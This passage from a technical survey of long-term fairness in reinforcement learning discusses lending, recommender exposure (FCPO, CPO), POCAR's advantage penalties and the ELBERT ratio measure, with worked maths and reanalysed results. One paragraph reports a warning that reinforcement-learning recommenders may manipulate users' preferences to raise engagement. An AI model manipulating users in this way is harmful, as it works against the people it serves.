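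Two groups can have similar qualification rates that are both low. In an example with the payoffs above, 40% of group A and 60% of group B are qualified at the start. If the lender is selective with both groups, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05 in five rounds, and more than 90% of each group is then qualified. If the lender approves everyone, the gap also shrinks to about 0.05, in nine rounds, but only 5% of A and 10% of B are then qualified. Either outcome would satisfy the constraint in the long run, so the reward is the lender's only reason to prefer the first.

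A reward that counts true positives and true negatives equally does not favour a qualified population over an unqualified one. If nobody is qualified, a lender that refuses everyone is always right and earns the full reward, with perfect parity on every measure. The published experiments avoid this because they give true negatives a reward of only 0.8, so the lender can earn 1 per round when everyone is qualified but at most 0.8 when nobody is.

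Steering a population to a better equilibrium also assumes that the population will settle into one. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) proves, for a related model with short-sighted decision-makers, that at least one equilibrium exists whenever the transitions and cut-offs vary continuously with the qualification rates. But even when there is only one equilibrium, qualification rates can oscillate around it without converging.

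Yin and colleagues say that nobody can truly validate such methods without deploying them on real populations, which "may be practically and ethically fraught". They add that unfair decisions or lower returns may be hard to justify to the people affected, especially since L-UCBFair's bounds rest on assumptions that may fail in practice. A lender using R-TD3 would also be unable to tell applicants how much unfairness its policy allows, because the method sets no limit.

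## Exposure in recommender systems: constrained policy optimization

A recommender system affects the people who make or sell items as well as the users who see them. An item that users rarely see gets few clicks, so a system that learns from clicks tends to keep recommending it rarely. *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) limits how much exposure popular items may receive over a whole sequence of recommendations. Its method, Fairness Constrained Policy Optimization (FCPO), applies a cumulative constraint to items instead of people. It also replaces the slowly adjusting multiplier with one computed from scratch for every policy update.

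### Popularity as a label that changes

Suppose items A and B are popular, while C and D belong to the *long tail*, the many items that few people see. The system must show two items at a time, one from each group. If users click on D more often than on C, the system learns to show D nearly every time. D soon becomes popular, but if it keeps its long-tail label, showing it still satisfies the rule, and C gets almost no exposure. Ge and colleagues use this example to argue that the labels must change along with exposure.

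In their experiments, the 20% of items with the most impressions form the popular group and the other 80% form the long tail. An item can change groups as the system shows it more or less often. In Wen and colleagues' lending model, by contrast, people never change groups.

### Popular items as a cost

Ge and colleagues describe recommendation as a CMDP:

- The state is a numerical summary of the user and of the last few items that the user responded to positively (five in the experiments).
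- The action is a list of $K$ items.
- The reward is the number of items on the list that get a positive response, such as a click.
- The cost $C$ is the number of items on the list that belong to the popular group.

They begin with a rule for a single list, which says that the number of popular items may be at most $\alpha$ times the number of long-tail items. Since the two numbers add up to $K$, this is the same as

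$$C(s_t,a_t) \le \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,K = \alpha' K.$$

Adding up both sides over $T$ steps, with a discount factor $\gamma_c$ for costs, gives the constraint that FCPO works with:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_c^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d, \qquad d = \alpha' K \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_c^t .$$

As in lending, a limit on the total lets the system offset lists full of popular items with lists that contain none.

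This cost is lowest when the system shows no popular items, which would leave the popular group without exposure, so it is not a disparity in the earlier sense. Parity in average exposure per item would give the popular fifth of the items a fifth of the places, so $\alpha'$ would be 0.2. The strictest limit that Ge and colleagues tested is 0.4, which allows the average popular item about 2.7 times the exposure of the average long-tail item. Their loosest setting, $\alpha' = 1$, has no effect because a list of $K$ items can't contain more than $K$ popular ones.

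### One step of constrained policy optimization

FCPO trains the policy with *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), a method that Achiam, Held and colleagues developed in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) for tasks such as teaching a robot to run without leaving a safe area. The policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and CPO changes it in small steps, each chosen so that the new policy should still meet the limit.

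The difficulty is to predict what a policy will do before trying it. A new policy leads users into different states, and the system has data only on the states that its current policy $\pi_k$ reached. CPO therefore assumes that the states stay as they are and only the actions change. Let $A(s,a)$ be the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much more return it brings than the current policy's average action in that state, and let $A_C(s,a)$ be the same quantity for cost. Write $J_C(\pi_k)$ for the current policy's expected total cost. CPO looks for the policy that solves

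$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta,$$

where the states come from the current policy and the actions from the new one.

The last condition defines the *trust region*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\bar D_{KL}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old ones, averaged over states, and $\delta$ caps it. The cap matters because the predictions are reliable only near the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the predictions match the true return in value and slope at the current policy, but not further away.

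A network has thousands of parameters, so even this problem is too hard to solve exactly. CPO simplifies it once more by treating return and cost as linear in the change of parameters $\Delta\theta$, and the divergence as quadratic. Let $w$ and $b$ be the gradients of return and cost, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence, and $v = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. The problem becomes

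$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; w^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad v + b^\top\Delta\theta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \le \delta.$$

With a single constraint, the solution has a closed form:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{1}{\nu}\,H^{-1}(w - \lambda b).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the cost limit and $\nu$ is the one for the trust region. Write $q_{wb}$ for $w^\top H^{-1} b$, and likewise $q_{ww}$ and $q_{bb}$. If the limit affects the step, then

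$$\nu = \sqrt{\frac{q_{ww} - q_{wb}^2/q_{bb}}{2\delta - v^2/q_{bb}}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\nu v + q_{wb}}{q_{bb}}.$$

If it doesn't, $\lambda$ is zero and the step simply follows the return as far as the trust region allows.

Sometimes the policy is so far over the limit that no step within the trust region can bring it back. CPO then ignores the return and takes a *recovery step*, which reduces the cost as much as possible:

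$$\Delta\theta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q_{bb}}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

Suppose a recommender has two parameters. Raising the first by one unit makes the recommender show more popular items, which adds 4 to the return and 1 to the cost. Raising the second matches items better to users' tastes, which adds 3 to the return and nothing to the cost. If $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.005$, a step can be at most 0.1 long.

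| Current cost | Change in the two parameters | $\lambda$ | Change in return | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 under the limit | +0.08, +0.06 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.08 |
| 0.06 under | +0.06, +0.08 | 1.75 | +0.48 | +0.06 |
| 0.06 over | −0.06, +0.08 | 6.25 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 0.20 over | −0.10, 0 | recovery step | −0.40 | −0.10 |

In the second row, the recommender uses exactly its remaining allowance and uses the rest of the step to improve matching. In the third, it removes the whole excess at once, and the better matching makes up for the lost return. In the last, it needs two recovery steps to get back to the limit.

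Before adopting a step, CPO checks it against the sampled data and shortens it until the estimated cost is acceptable. (It also avoids inverting $H$, which would be far too large, by using an iterative approximation.)

### A fresh multiplier or a gradual one

The bank that alternated between two policies updated its multiplier gradually, and the same method would respond more slowly than CPO here. If the recommender is 0.06 over the limit and its multiplier starts at zero, one update with a step size of 0.5 raises the multiplier to 0.03. The recommender will continue to add popular items until the multiplier passes 4, whereas CPO uses 6.25 immediately. In the bank's problem, CPO would raise the probability of policy A a little at a time and stop at one third instead of alternating between the two policies.

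Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a gradually adjusted multiplier on simulated robots, using the same trust region for both. The gradual multiplier usually found a policy that met the limit, but it often overshot or undershot on the way. In one task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. The constraint value then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simpler tasks but sometimes greatly reduced the return. CPO kept the constraint value close to the limit in all the tasks.

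CPO's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Even if each update solved the trust-region problem exactly, the new policy's cost could exceed the limit by as much as

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. With the values from the robot experiments, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, this is about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 200, so an $\epsilon_C$ of just 0.04 makes the bound meaningless. The linear approximation and the sampling add errors that the formula leaves out. If the sample happens to contain few popular items, for example, the system underestimates $v$ and takes a step that breaks the real limit.

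Achiam and colleagues compensate for approximation error by constraining a larger cost, which adds the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. In their tests, this offset nearly all of the error. FCPO's cost is the number of popular items, with no such margin.

### Accuracy and exposure on MovieLens

Ge and colleagues tested FCPO on two sets of MovieLens film ratings, one with 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films and one with about a million ratings of 3,706 films. They trained on the earlier 80% of each user's ratings and tested on the rest. Their baselines included matrix factorization (MF), which predicts ratings from learned user and film profiles, and LIRD, a reinforcement learning recommender without a fairness constraint. Their fairness baseline was FOE, which re-ranks another method's recommendations to equalise the groups' exposure.

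The table gives results for lists of ten films, in percent. Recall is the share of a user's held-out films that the list contains. The Gini index is 0 when all films get equal exposure and approaches 100 when a few films get nearly all of it.

| Method | Recall (100K) | Popular films (100K) | Gini (100K) | Recall (1M) | Popular films (1M) | Gini (1M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF | 3.8 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 2.4 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
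| LIRD | 5.5 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 3.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| MF with FOE | 2.2 | 91.9 | 84.1 | 1.5 | 98.8 | 91.1 |
| FCPO, $\alpha' = 1$ | 8.6 | 90.4 | 98.1 | 4.5 | 96.9 | 99.7 |
| FCPO, $\alpha' = 0.8$ | 5.8 | 68.3 | 96.9 | 3.2 | 68.3 | 99.1 |
| FCPO, $\alpha' = 0.4$ | 1.7 | 36.7 | 74.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 88.3 |

FCPO with $\alpha' = 1$ had the highest recall on both datasets. Ge and colleagues present this setting as a light fairness constraint, but since it can never bind, its accuracy is evidence for the training method and not for constrained fairness. (LIRD's scores on another accuracy measure, NDCG, are identical to those of a different baseline on both datasets, probably through a copying error, so recall is the safer comparison.)

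Tightening the limit moved exposure to the long tail but greatly reduced accuracy. On the smaller dataset, recall fell by four fifths between the loosest and the strictest setting. On the larger one, FCPO failed to meet its strictest limit, and popular films took 63% of the places instead of at most 40%. The gap is large, though the two figures need not agree exactly, because the limit applies to a discounted total during training and the table shows exposure during testing.

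The middle setting reproduces the problem with item D. On the larger dataset, it reduced the popular films' share from 97% to 68%, but the Gini index barely changed. An index of 99.1 would result if about 33 of the 3,706 films shared all the exposure equally. The constraint moved places from one group to the other, but a handful of films still filled most of them. Group limits can also miss new items, which start in the long tail with everything else that few people watch. *Enhancing New-item Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems* (2025) found that existing methods left the coverage of new items near zero.

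The FOE baseline was at a disadvantage. Re-ranking all films takes too long, so Ge and colleagues gave it only the 200 films that the underlying recommender ranked highest. That recommender strongly favors popular films, and even the smaller dataset has more than 300 of them, so FOE often had few long-tail films to promote. On a single processor core, FOE took 397 hours to re-rank 800 films on the larger dataset, while FCPO took under 12 hours to choose from all 3,706.

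### Four hundred recommendations

For the long-term test, Ge and colleagues made 400 recommendations in a row and let the films' labels change with their exposure. FCPO trained throughout, while MF with FOE received new labels and retrained only after every 100 recommendations. FCPO reached a much lower Gini index and a much lower share of popular films, with better accuracy, though its results fluctuated more. Ge and colleagues were unsure whether the fairness gap would eventually close.

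FCPO's advantage may come from updating more often rather than from planning ahead. The baseline's fairness improved each time it received new labels and then levelled off, so more frequent labels might have helped it too. FCPO's state also contains only the user's profile and recent history, not the films' current popularity or each group's exposure so far. The policy therefore cannot account in advance for a film moving into the popular group because it is shown often. It can only adapt once the costs change.

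### Old ratings in place of users

These tests use records of past behaviour in place of live users. The average user in the smaller dataset rated 106 of the 1,682 films, so the response is unknown for about 94% of user-film pairs. Recall counts a recommended film as a miss if the user never rated it, even if they would have liked it. Long-tail films have few ratings, so this scoring probably exaggerates the accuracy lost by recommending them.

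The recorded users also can't react to the recommendations by, for example, acquiring a taste for obscure films or leaving the site out of boredom. The system updates a user's history after a positive response, but that response comes from the old ratings. Over the 400 steps, the main change is in the count of how often the system has shown each film. The borrowers in Yin and colleagues' work did react, although the researchers invented those reactions. The MovieLens results are therefore evidence that FCPO can shift exposure, but they provide little evidence of how real users would respond to the shift.

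Newer datasets fill some of the gaps. KuaiRec, collected from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, has a test set with responses for more than 99% of the possible pairs of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. Even data this complete can't show how a year of different recommendations would have changed those users' tastes.

### Retests and alternatives

Lu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation*, retested FCPO with simulated users based on KuaiRec and on KuaiRand, a second Kuaishou dataset. A model trained on the records predicts each user's response, and a session lasts up to 20 recommendations. The fairness measure is the absolute difference in exposure between groups. Their own method, LHRL, accounts for a video's age. More than 90% of the videos they studied reached peak engagement within a week, so a rule that promotes all long-tail videos alike may push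 many that viewers no longer want. They also tried adding a reward based on a video's lifecycle to FCPO.

| Method | Total reward (KuaiRec) | Exposure gap (KuaiRec) | Total reward (KuaiRand) | Exposure gap (KuaiRand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no fairness term | 11.9 | 0.14 | 7.1 | 0.37 |
| FCPO | 6.8 | 0.61 | 11.0 | 0.31 |
| FCPO with lifecycle reward | 7.2 | 0.43 | 11.7 | 0.25 |
| LHRL | 15.6 | 0.01 | 12.7 | 0.18 |

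FCPO's strong results from 2021 did not carry over reliably to a new setting. On KuaiRec, it was less fair and earned less reward than TD3, which has no fairness term. It did much better on KuaiRand, but its exposure gap varied so widely over five runs that the standard deviation (0.38) was larger than the mean. LHRL's gap on KuaiRand varied almost as much, so LHRL's lead over FCPO there is uncertain.

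These simulators also favour fair methods by design, because unfair recommendations can end a session early. The same is true of the simulator in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026), where users leave after three consecutive items from the most popular 20%. The paper's method tries to shift users' preferences gradually towards long-tail items rather than cap exposure. On KuaiRec, with sessions of up to 30 items, it earned more than twice the total reward of SQN, a method without a fairness goal. The reward per item was only 7% higher, and the rest of the gain came from longer sessions, which depend heavily on the exit rule. Exposure was still very unequal, with Gini indices between 94.7 and 98.2. Xia and colleagues did not compare their method with FCPO, and they leave studies with real users to future work.

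The stated aim of Xia and colleagues' method is to change what users like in order to help sellers, which could be seen as manipulation. Gohar and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning recommenders may manipulate users' opinions and preferences to increase engagement. A cap on exposure does not depend on changing users' preferences, though it may lead to recommendations they don't want.

Some exposure targets may not need reinforcement learning, because a platform can count exposure exactly as it goes. *FARE* (Chinta, Tran and Katukuri, 2026) uses that count in a simple controller, which raises the scores of categories below their target share of top positions and lowers the scores of those above it. The controller makes larger corrections where the click predictions are uncertain, since overriding those does less harm. In tests with five categories based on KuaiRand, it reduced the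 total deviation from the targets from 0.122 to 0.010, while the two learned policies reduced it only to 0.099 and 0.089. Chinta and colleagues attribute the difference to the weak signal from any single recommendation, which hardly changes a cumulative share. The learned policies pursued a weighted reward and did not use CPO, so this is not a direct test of FCPO. As with MovieLens, no user saw the new rankings, so the estimated loss of engagement comes from a model.

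The controller performed poorly when it had to pursue a second goal. In a synthetic test that also rewarded variety among the top positions, its deviation rose from 0.024 to 0.632 as the weight on variety increased, which is worse than having no fairness rule. The deviation of one learned policy rose only from 0.034 to 0.088. To handle several goals, *FAIRGate* (2026) has an AI agent choose a rule for each request, such as a minimum share for long-tail items or a cap on concentration. A cap on concentration would address the problem of item D, which FCPO's group limit leaves open, but a system that applies a rule to each request can't balance one list against another. For a platform with a few fixed categories and a single exposure target, the controller is the better-supported choice. Learning a policy makes more sense when goals compete or when today's recommendations change what users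 will want later, though the second case can't be tested with logged data.

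## Incident monitoring, loans and vaccines: penalties on the advantage

A simulation can show how people might react to a rule over time, but only under assumptions about their behaviour. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues simulated bank lending, college admissions and the monitoring of incidents at several sites to study the effects of simple decision rules over many rounds. Later studies, including *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, reused the lending simulation. In *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022), Yu, Qin and colleagues tested a method called POCAR on the lending and monitoring simulations and on one of vaccine distribution. POCAR penalises unfair decisions inside the learning algorithm by lowering their advantage, rather than setting a limit on total disparity.

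### A fair rule over many rounds

The lending simulation extends Liu and colleagues' model from one round to many. One bank maximises its profit in each round, while another does so subject to equal opportunity. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes two results.

The equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower cut-off for the group with lower credit scores. That group's scores then fell further, and the gap between the groups grew wider than under the profit-maximising bank. But the group also received many more loans, so whether the rule helped depends on whether credit scores or access to loans is the better measure of welfare.

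The simulation also showed that approval rates can be equal in every round but unequal overall. Suppose a bank approves 50% of the qualified applicants in both groups in year one and 90% in year two. Group A has 80 qualified applicants in the first year and 20 in the second, while group B has 20 and then 80. Over the two years, the bank approves 58 of A's 100 qualified applicants and 82 of B's. The disparity is zero in each year, so even the strictest limit on the sum of yearly disparities would allow this outcome. Srinivasan calls it an instance of Simpson's paradox.

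Yu and colleagues measure disparity from running totals, which would show the gap between 58% and 82%. In lending, their measure is the difference between the groups' approval rates among all applicants so far who would have repaid. Here $\bar D_t$ denotes this cumulative measure, and $D$ denotes the disparity of a single round.

### Two penalties and one loan

Yu and colleagues developed POCAR because they doubted that methods for constrained Markov decision processes work well in practice. They argue that these methods meet the constraint only on average and after unlimited training. They also say that training takes much longer with these methods, and that the policy may still violate the constraint often and perform poorly when training ends.

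POCAR modifies *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard method that, like CPO, improves a policy in small steps. PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Let $\rho$ be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $\hat A$ be its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

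$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right),$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a good action had a probability of 0.50, PPO gains nothing by raising it above 0.60. This discourages large changes without the trust-region calculation that CPO needs.

POCAR replaces $\hat A$ with

$$\hat A_\beta = \beta_0\,\hat A + \beta_1 \min(0,\;\omega - \bar D_t) + \beta_2 \min(0,\;\bar D_t - \bar D_{t+1}),$$

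where $\omega$ is the tolerated disparity and the last term applies only if $\bar D_t$ is above $\omega$. The term with $\beta_1$ is a *level penalty*, which applies when the disparity is already too high. The term with $\beta_2$ is a *change penalty*, which applies when a disparity that is too high rises further.

Suppose a bank has so far approved 2 of 4 qualified applicants from the favoured group and 3 of 10 from the other group. The approval rates are 50% and 30%, so the disparity is 0.20, above the tolerance of 0.05. The next applicant comes from the favoured group and would repay. The bank is equally likely to approve or refuse, and the weights are $\beta_0 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0.5$.

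| | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Original advantage | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Disparity afterwards | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Level penalty, $0.5 \times (0.05 - 0.20)$ | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Change penalty | −0.05 | 0 |
| Adjusted advantage | −0.105 | −0.095 |

Approval had a higher advantage than refusal before the penalties but has a lower one afterwards, so POCAR shifts the policy slightly towards refusing such applicants. This lowers the favoured group's approval rate without giving anyone in the other group a loan.

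Only the change penalty caused this reversal. The level penalty depends on the disparity before the decision, so it is the same for both actions. Yu and colleagues intend it to draw the system towards a tolerable disparity, but any term $b(s)$ that depends only on the state drops out of the average policy gradient, because the action probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0.$$

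Clipping can leave a small effect because PPO clips positive and negative advantages differently, and a limited sample adds noise. Neither consistently shifts the policy toward the fairer action.

The change penalty does distinguish between actions, but it weakens over a long episode. If the bank had already approved 200 of 400 qualified applicants from the favoured group, approving the next one would raise the disparity by only about 0.001. The penalty would be about 0.0006, far too small to reverse the bank's preference.

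The tolerance $\omega$ therefore determines when the penalties start but doesn't limit the disparity, because a sufficiently profitable action can outweigh the penalties however high the disparity is. The lending policy's only inputs are the applicant's score and group, so for a given score and group it treats applicants the same whether the current disparity is 0.02 or 0.20.

POCAR's penalties come from Lyapunov methods in control theory, which prove that a system is stable by finding a quantity that falls whenever the system is outside its target. POCAR only discourages increases, so it does not inherit the guarantee of stability.

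### Penalising the reward instead

A simpler approach is to subtract the penalty from the reward, so that PPO maximises the total of

$$r_t - \zeta \max(0,\;\bar D_t - \omega).$$

This resembles a Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier. Yu and colleagues object that the designer must choose the weight $\zeta$, and that choice can be hard to justify. The policy may also exploit a badly chosen weight, for example by collecting small rewards that carry no risk of a penalty and never achieving the main goal. In a poster, they say that POCAR changes "how-to-optimize" but not "what-to-optimize".

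POCAR nevertheless has weights of its own, and an appendix by Yu and colleagues shows that they differ between the experiments:

| | Incidents | Loans | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| POCAR: original advantage ($\beta_0$) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.6 |
| POCAR: level penalty ($\beta_1$) | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| POCAR: change penalty ($\beta_2$) | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| PPO with a reward penalty ($\zeta$) | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |

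Three weights are at least as hard to justify as one. For loans and vaccines, Yu and colleagues also rescale each part of the adjusted advantage to a common range before adding the parts together. The strength of a penalty then depends on how a disparity compares with others in the data, which makes the weights harder to interpret.

Unlike POCAR's change penalty, a penalty in the reward also covers later disparities, because the advantage of an action includes its effect on all later rewards. In the example with 400 earlier applicants, the extra approval raises the disparity by about 0.001 in every subsequent round. These increases add up to roughly 0.1 over the next 100 rounds, but POCAR's change penalty includes only the first.

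This matters most when a lender accepts some disparity early to reduce it later, which a cumulative constraint is meant to allow. POCAR penalises the early rise and gives no credit for the later fall. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) makes the same objection, that POCAR considers the disparity only one step ahead. It also points out that $\bar D_t$ depends on the history of decisions, whereas POCAR's derivation treats it as a property of the current state.

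### Incidents at five and ten sites

In the monitoring simulation, a policy divides six units of attention among several sites each round. The number of incidents at a site is random, with an average equal to the site's incident rate, and each unit can discover one incident. A site's rate falls by 0.1 for every unit it receives and rises by 0.1 if it receives none. The reward is 1 for each discovered incident and −0.25 for each missed one. The disparity is the largest difference between any two sites in the share of incidents discovered so far.

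The greedy rule from D'Amour and colleagues' study places each unit where it is most likely to discover an incident. In that study, it discovered the most incidents and was the fairest rule. Yu and colleagues found that with five sites, all versions of PPO earned more reward than the greedy rule. The greedy rule ended with the lowest disparity, but POCAR and PPO with a reward penalty kept disparity low more consistently along the way.

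The greedy rule, which the original study had rated best on both counts, failed when the number of sites doubled from five to ten. Incident rates rose out of control and its reward collapsed, because the rule tends to concentrate all six units of attention on one site at a time. With five sites, this lowers the attended site's rate by 0.6 and raises the other four by a total of 0.4, so the sum of the rates still falls. With ten sites, the other nine rise by a total of 0.9, so the sum grows by 0.3 per round. Spreading the six units over six of the ten sites would reduce the sum by 0.2 per round.

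POCAR did best in this harder version. It earned more than PPO with a reward penalty and had a lower disparity. CPO matched POCAR's disparity and earned more than POCAR early in the episode.

The reported reward includes a fairness term, which Yu and colleagues give as the reason PPO without a penalty scored worse with five sites. An unfair policy therefore scores worse on both reward and fairness, so these comparisons are weaker evidence that POCAR improves fairness and utility separately.

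The reward also increases when the agent discovers incidents, but not when it prevents them. With five sites, CPO scored poorly because it soon reduced the incident rates to zero, leaving nothing to discover. Zero incidents would be the best possible outcome in most real settings. PPO learned to keep the rates in a range where it could continue to find incidents.

*Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* repeated the five-site experiment and found a disparity of only about 0.05 for PPO without a fairness penalty. All the methods had almost the same low disparity, so the original problem is of little use for comparing them. In a harder version, with 30 units of attention and a reward that counts only missed incidents, the paper's proposed method had both a higher reward and a lower disparity than POCAR.

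### Loans with seven score levels

The lending experiment has seven credit score levels and two equally common groups, one of which starts with lower scores. The reward is the change in the bank's cash. Besides the learned policies, Yu and colleagues tested a greedy bank that maximises profit and a bank that also satisfies equal opportunity. They gave the equal-opportunity bank the true score distributions and repayment probabilities, which the learned policies did not have.

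The equal-opportunity bank was the fairest and made a large profit. POCAR earned more, and its disparity was competitive. Its lead over PPO with a reward penalty was smaller than in the monitoring experiment, and Yu and colleagues attribute this to the lending task being simpler. CPO was among the fairest but made no profit.

Both POCAR and PPO with a reward penalty earned more than PPO with no penalty. PPO with no penalty could have learned the same policies, so its lower profit probably means that training had not found the best policy. The result is therefore weak evidence that fairness itself increases profit. Yu and colleagues observe that the policies that made more loans generally earned more. CPO may have learned to refuse most applicants in both groups, which would keep both the disparity and the profit low.

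In the rerun in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, the disparity was about 0.16 for PPO without a penalty, above 0.08 for both POCAR and PPO with a reward penalty, and 0.02 for the paper's own method. POCAR removed less than half of the disparity, leaving it at more than 16 times the test's tolerance $\omega$ of 0.005. The rerun used different weights from Yu and colleagues, and better tuning might have reduced the disparity further.

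*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that POCAR, like the earlier methods, assumes the lender knows which refused applicants would have repaid.

### Vaccines in a karate club

The vaccine problem comes from *Fair treatment allocations in social networks* (Atwood, Srinivasan et al., 2019). A disease spreads between neighbours in a social network. If each sick neighbour infects a healthy person with probability $\tau$, a healthy person with $n$ sick neighbours falls ill with probability $1-(1-\tau)^n$. The policy can vaccinate one person per round, and the vaccine protects only people who have not yet been infected.

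Fairness is harder to achieve in vaccine allocation than in lending. Atwood and colleagues considered a chain of 11 people with a single vaccine. No plan chosen before the first infection, even a random one, gives everyone the same expected amount of illness. A plan that depends on who falls ill first can equalize it, but leads to more illness overall than the most efficient plan.

Another simulation used a real network of friendships among 34 members of a karate club. Without vaccines, the members had 58 sick days in total over 20 rounds. Vaccinating the best-connected members first reduced the total to about 25. But members with a middling number of connections then became the worst off, because they faced a fairly high risk and had low priority for a vaccine.

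Yu and colleagues used the same network but reduced the chance of recovery from 50% to 0.5% per round, so about nine in ten people infected at the start would still be ill after 20 rounds. They divided the club into two communities and compared the number of vaccinations per new infection in each. This measure can't detect the problem of the middling members, because they may belong to either community. It also counts vaccinations of people who are already ill, so a policy could reduce the disparity without protecting anyone.

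POCAR had no advantage over PPO with a reward penalty in this experiment. Both quickly brought the disparity close to zero and earned more reward than the other methods, with PPO earning slightly more than POCAR. The disparity kept growing under PPO without a penalty and under a rule that vaccinates the person with the most neighbours. CPO earned the least reward but was again among the fairest methods.

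The rerun in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* also found POCAR and the reward penalty almost equally fair on the original problem. In a harder version, where recovered people could become susceptible again, the reward penalty reduced the disparity to 0.01 but greatly lowered the reward, while POCAR left a relatively large disparity. Whether it is better to penalise the reward or the advantage therefore seems to depend on the problem.

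### The case against constrained methods

Yu and colleagues predicted that constrained methods would still violate fairness after a realistic amount of training. Their experiments do not support this for CPO, the only such method they tested. CPO was among the fairest methods for loans and vaccines and matched POCAR with ten sites. Its weakness was low reward, which in the five-site experiment came from preventing incidents that would have added to the reward. The paper and its appendix do not give the limit that CPO had to meet. A very strict limit could explain the low rewards for loans and vaccines.

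The evidence on speed is more favourable to POCAR, which trained two to three times faster than CPO in the monitoring experiment. But CPO is one of the more computationally demanding constrained methods. PPO with a gradually adjusted Lagrange multiplier would have been a closer comparison, because it differs from the fixed reward penalty only in how it sets the penalty's weight. FOCOPS, which uses first-order approximations, is another candidate. According to OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, it has a worst-case bound on the constraint for its optimal update.

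CPO and several Lagrangian methods have bounds, however loose, that cover finite training, so the objection that constrained methods work only after unlimited training is too broad. POCAR has no such bound. A designer who wants total disparity to stay below 1.0 over ten rounds can give that number to a constrained method, but with POCAR they would have to try different weights and measure the result. Yu and colleagues list a stricter version, perhaps based on a constrained Markov decision process, as future work.

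## Groups whose demand changes over time: a ratio instead of a sum

As the example of Simpson's paradox showed, a lender can approve equal shares of two groups every year and still approve unequal shares overall. This can happen when the number of qualified applicants changes over time, because yearly rates leave that number out. In *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, Xu, Deng and colleagues therefore object to every measure that adds up rates or gaps round by round. They propose Equal Long-term Benefit Rate (ELBERT), which adds up people over the whole trajectory before dividing. In the lending example, it divides the total number of qualified applicants approved in each group by the group's total number of qualified applicants.

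### Counting people instead of rounds

Suppose a college has two admission rounds, and far more people apply in the first.

| Group | Qualified applicants accepted, round 1 | Round 2 | Sum of the two rates | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 1 of 10 | 1.0 | 91 of 110 (83%) |
| B | 10 of 100 | 9 of 10 | 1.0 | 19 of 110 (17%) |

The summed rates are equal, even though the college accepted nearly five times as many people from A. One acceptance in the second round adds as much to the sum as ten in the first round.

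A sum of absolute gaps would detect this disparity, because the gap is 0.8 in each round and the total is 1.6 out of a possible 2. Yin and colleagues' squared gaps would detect it too. But both measures give the two rounds equal weight, even though each group has a hundred qualified applicants in the first round and only ten in the second.

Xu and colleagues give an example of a disparity that absolute and squared gaps also miss. A bank approves 0 of 1 blue applicant and 0 of 100 red applicants in one round, then 100 of 100 blue applicants and 1 of 1 red applicant in the next. The gap in approval rates is zero in both rounds, yet the overall rates are 100/101 for blue applicants and 1/101 for red applicants.

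Adding up gaps can also make a lender treat members of the same group differently. Suppose the bank gives its one red approval to someone in the crowded first round and refuses the lone red applicant in the second. It has approved as many red applicants as before, but the sum of absolute gaps rises from 0 to 1.01. A bank that wants a low total therefore favours red applicants who apply when few others do. Xu and colleagues call this *temporal discrimination*.

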